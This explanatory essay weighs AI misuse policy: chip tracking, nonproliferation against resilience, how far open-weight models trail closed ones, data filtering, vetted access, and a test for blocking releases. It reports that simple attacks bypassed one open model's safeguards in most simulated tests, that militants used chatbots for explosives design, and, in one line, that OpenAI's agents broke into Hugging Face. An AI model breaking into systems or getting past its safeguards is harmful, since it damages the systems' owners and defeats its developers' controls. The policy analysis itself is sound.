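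Their plan has three parts. Governments would track advanced AI chips so that a hostile group could not quietly collect enough to train or run a powerful model. Developers would guard the weights of dangerous models rather than publish them. They would also add safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks but still let vetted virologists use it for their work. Each part covers a gap in the others. For example, a thief with stolen weights still needs chips, and an attacker with neither might ask a hosted model for help if it had no safeguards.

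### Nonproliferation or resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation policies for AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI has no equivalent of fissile material, since its main techniques are widely known, and that other countries can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to withhold a capability would therefore have to keep adding controls. It might start by licensing releases, then restrict open-weight models, and eventually limit who can use hosted ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop, and whether they would restrict the movement of researchers between countries.

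They do not oppose every control, but they want stronger justification for a rule the more it acts on predicted harms, burdens people other than the attacker, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They consider export controls on chips modest by this standard, and say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why chips are a weaker chokepoint than uranium. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first model able to guide a novice through making a virus costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds a year. Matching it would cost about $12 million after four years and $1.4 million after six. A regulator that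 watched only projects above $100 million would start to miss models with this ability after little more than two years.

Toner compares this to a world in which a small nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks chip controls are much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest computing clusters, which may have hundreds of thousands of chips, than for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

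Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience, meaning society's capacity to block, withstand and recover from attacks. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. In biology, they suggest screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the defences. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI, and they would still help if powerful models became cheap to train.

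Getting governments to build resilience is difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, that the American government is not known for being good at this, and that its record so far is underwhelming. A president can restrict a few companies much more quickly. It would therefore be unfair to compare nonproliferation as governments would really carry it out with an ideal version of resilience.

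Toner's proposal combines the two. She calls the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. She supports modest delays, including the current practice of keeping the most capable models private for some months before open equivalents appear. Better forecasting also helps, because governments can start preparing earlier.

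Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution and would allow time for other defences, though Toner reads them as wanting to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about how long governments should maintain nonproliferation and how intrusive it may become. Toner warns that her own approach could also fail, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

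### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The length of the buffer depends largely on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually estimate this lag by finding the first closed model that did as well as a given open one and counting the time between their releases. Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

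Two estimates cover hacking in particular, one in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and one in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2026 | Average of the leaders | 4 |
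| Tom's Hardware, reporting Mozilla | Length of tasks, data to September 2026 | Fitted trend | 4.4 |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was four months behind on 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill. It was nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025 the institute measured a gap of six to ten months.

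The real delay may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, from the WeirdML benchmark team, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies may also have private models that reach a score before any public one does. Many people who download the largest models cannot run them. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for it has at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores noticeably lower, so an attacker with modest equipment is further behind than the table implies, unless he rents computers or uses a hosting service.

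A few months is also a long time when models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3.

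None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The general indexes are probably the best available guide, though they combine tests of very different skills.

### What a few months can buy

Anthropic tried to use the buffer in April 2026. It judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could break into software largely by itself, so it gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly capable. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, and Barry's longer estimate leaves some doubt about whether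 GLM-5.3 had fully caught up.

Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, so in five months a well-staffed company could probably fix most of the vulnerabilities it found. Many schools and hospitals would still be slow to install the patches. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about such poorly defended systems and call Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

Biological defences take longer. The DNA-screening rules that the White House ordered in May 2025 take full effect 29 months later, in October 2027, which is more than four times the largest estimate in the table. Toner also suggests universal flu vaccines, better disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. A government could perhaps buy masks in a few months, but developing a new kind of vaccine would take longer.

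Governments can start preparing before a dangerous model appears. Toner argued that for one threat, models that help novices make known pathogens, the warning was already clear when OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. If the laboratory trial with 153 novices is a fair guide, that help arrived more slowly than many experts expected. Governments may therefore have had much longer to prepare for this threat than the open-weight lag alone would give them.

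A delay can also save lives even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose a release would cause 10,000 expected deaths a year until a vaccine or some other defence ended the danger. If that defence would arrive on the same date either way, publishing four months later would prevent about 3,300 deaths. For harms this large, even a few months' delay seems worthwhile.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

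Developers can withhold a capability by leaving the relevant material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues used software to remove documents likely to help with biological threats, then trained language models from scratch on the rest. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The models did badly on questions about the filtered subject but about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated questions. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge far better than models with safeguards added after training.

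This is promising for open-weight models, whose other safeguards are often easy to remove. But filtering only limits what a model learns in training, and the model can still understand a document that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use hazardous information supplied with a question, and they recommend combining filtering with other protections. This weakness is more serious for an agent that can search the internet. The models in the study were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of what its developers left out.

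The Arc Institute did something similar with Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. Other researchers later showed that people could partly undo the effect of the exclusion.

Leaving data on dangerous viruses out of a model's training makes the model less useful to everyone who studies those viruses, including vaccine researchers, because the developer would have to train a second model to give that knowledge only to people it trusts. Exclusion suits biology better than hacking, because few people need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, whereas finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it.

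Database owners could restrict access to the data. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that recommends controls on the biological tools and datasets most open to misuse. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, worries more about what universities and research institutes publish, because drug companies already keep much of their data private. She proposes tiered access that would still let legitimate scientists get the most sensitive data. Owens notes that any restriction risks slowing science. Restrictions would also work mainly for new data, because nobody can take back the sequences already in public databases.

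### Access for vetted users

Vetted access avoids the main drawback of data exclusion because approved people can still use the capability. Project Glasswing is one example. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced hacking requests while a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

People outside these groups get less help with biology and chemistry. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most requests in these fields to an older model that the company considers safer, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, but Owens reports that the company does not offer protein design to general users of its most capable model. A biologist without special access therefore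 goes without some of the most useful help available.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, writing for Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, say that quietly limiting a model is worse than having it refuse outright. A refusal is at least obvious, whereas with a quiet limit a newer version may do worse than an older one and the user cannot tell why. This is one company's experience, but a developer could address the complaint fairly easily by telling users when a restriction applies.

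Developers mostly decide who gets access to restricted capabilities. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI companies could "piggyback" on the protocols that drug companies follow for handling dangerous material. This would be quick but would favour large firms. A small university laboratory may have no such protocol, and a scientist in a country where the AI company does not operate may have no way to apply.

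Governments intervene inconsistently. American officials used export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, but the White House's voluntary review of models for hacking risks reportedly does not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An independent body could check applicants for access instead, as one already does for the withheld data on redesigned toxins. It would have less commercial interest in the outcome but probably could not process millions of users.

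### Keeping the weights private

A developer that keeps a model's weights private also controls its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude. AISI likewise found that safeguards posed little obstacle when it tested recent open-weight models.

Closed models are not secure either. The Irish Times reports University of Cambridge research showing that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for tasks including designing explosive devices. The developers of all five forbid this. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can respond after discovering such a failure.

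Withholding the weights also has drawbacks. Users lose the privacy and control that an open-weight model gives them, and some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights. Open models are also usually cheaper, which helps attackers as well as other users. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

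Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument applies best to organisations that can quickly set up and run such a system, and Hugging Face is unusually good at that.

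Withholding a model may achieve little if another company publishes an equivalent one. As in the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious developer determines when a capability becomes public. Other developers can delay that only by making sure their own models aren't the first to provide it.

### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for building websites, and describes himself as "firmly in the open-weights camp". In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) proposes placing duties on whoever controls each decision. Developers would answer for testing and release, hosting sites for the integrity of the files, product builders for what an agent has permission to do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars have separate duties.

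He would let a government block a release only in exceptional cases, with clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already access?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, and not merely shift access to another country or channel?

He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or comparable harm to whole systems, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, though he thought one eventually would. The first question tests marginal risk. A closed model should count in the comparison only to the extent that attackers can get dangerous help from it, since otherwise a well-guarded model would become an argument for publishing an unguarded one.

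GLM-5.3, released after Buytaert wrote, is a good test case for hacking. Fasano and colleagues think it significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. But most of what hackers could do with it is theft, extortion and disruption. Shutting down a country's power grid would be catastrophic, but success in a simulation is weak evidence that the model could do this, because some simulated networks, such as AISI's, have no active defenders. The answer to the first question is therefore probably "not clearly".

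An American government would find it even harder to answer yes to the second question, because Zhipu is in China. A ban on using GLM-5.3 in the United States would mostly hinder law-abiding companies. Blocking American open-weight models would not help much either. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the best of them, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, while the best Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind, so attackers would still have had the better model. The Chinese government could have stopped Zhipu before publication, which might have given defenders a few more months to install patches. Buytaert's questions leave open whether a delay counts as a meaningful reduction, but by Toner's argument it should, at least if someone is using the time.

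In biology, if 40% of novices could complete the core tasks of the laboratory trial with a new open-weight model, compared with about 7% with existing open models, that would be strong evidence for answering yes to the first question. It would not be conclusive, because the trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a harmless virus, but a pandemic is so destructive that a much smaller improvement could matter. The answer to the second question would depend on timing, because blocking the model would keep the capability from most attackers only until somebody else published an equivalent. If one was already on a foreign website, blocking the model would achieve almost nothing.

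The main problem with the test in biology is that it requires clear evidence. The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its results came out only in 2026. Guerra points out in The Irish Times that nobody can test the whole process, because someone would have to build a biological weapon. A developer that wanted to publish would rarely wait for such a trial, so under Buytaert's rule the release would usually go ahead before there was clear evidence either way, and nobody could reverse it. A government could instead require a temporary hold on the open release of any model clearly more capable in biology than existing open models, and lift it if a trial found little effect. The hold would delay vaccine researchers' access to the new model by some months. There is less reason for such a hold on a model that is dangerous only in hacking, because hacking tests don't need a laboratory.
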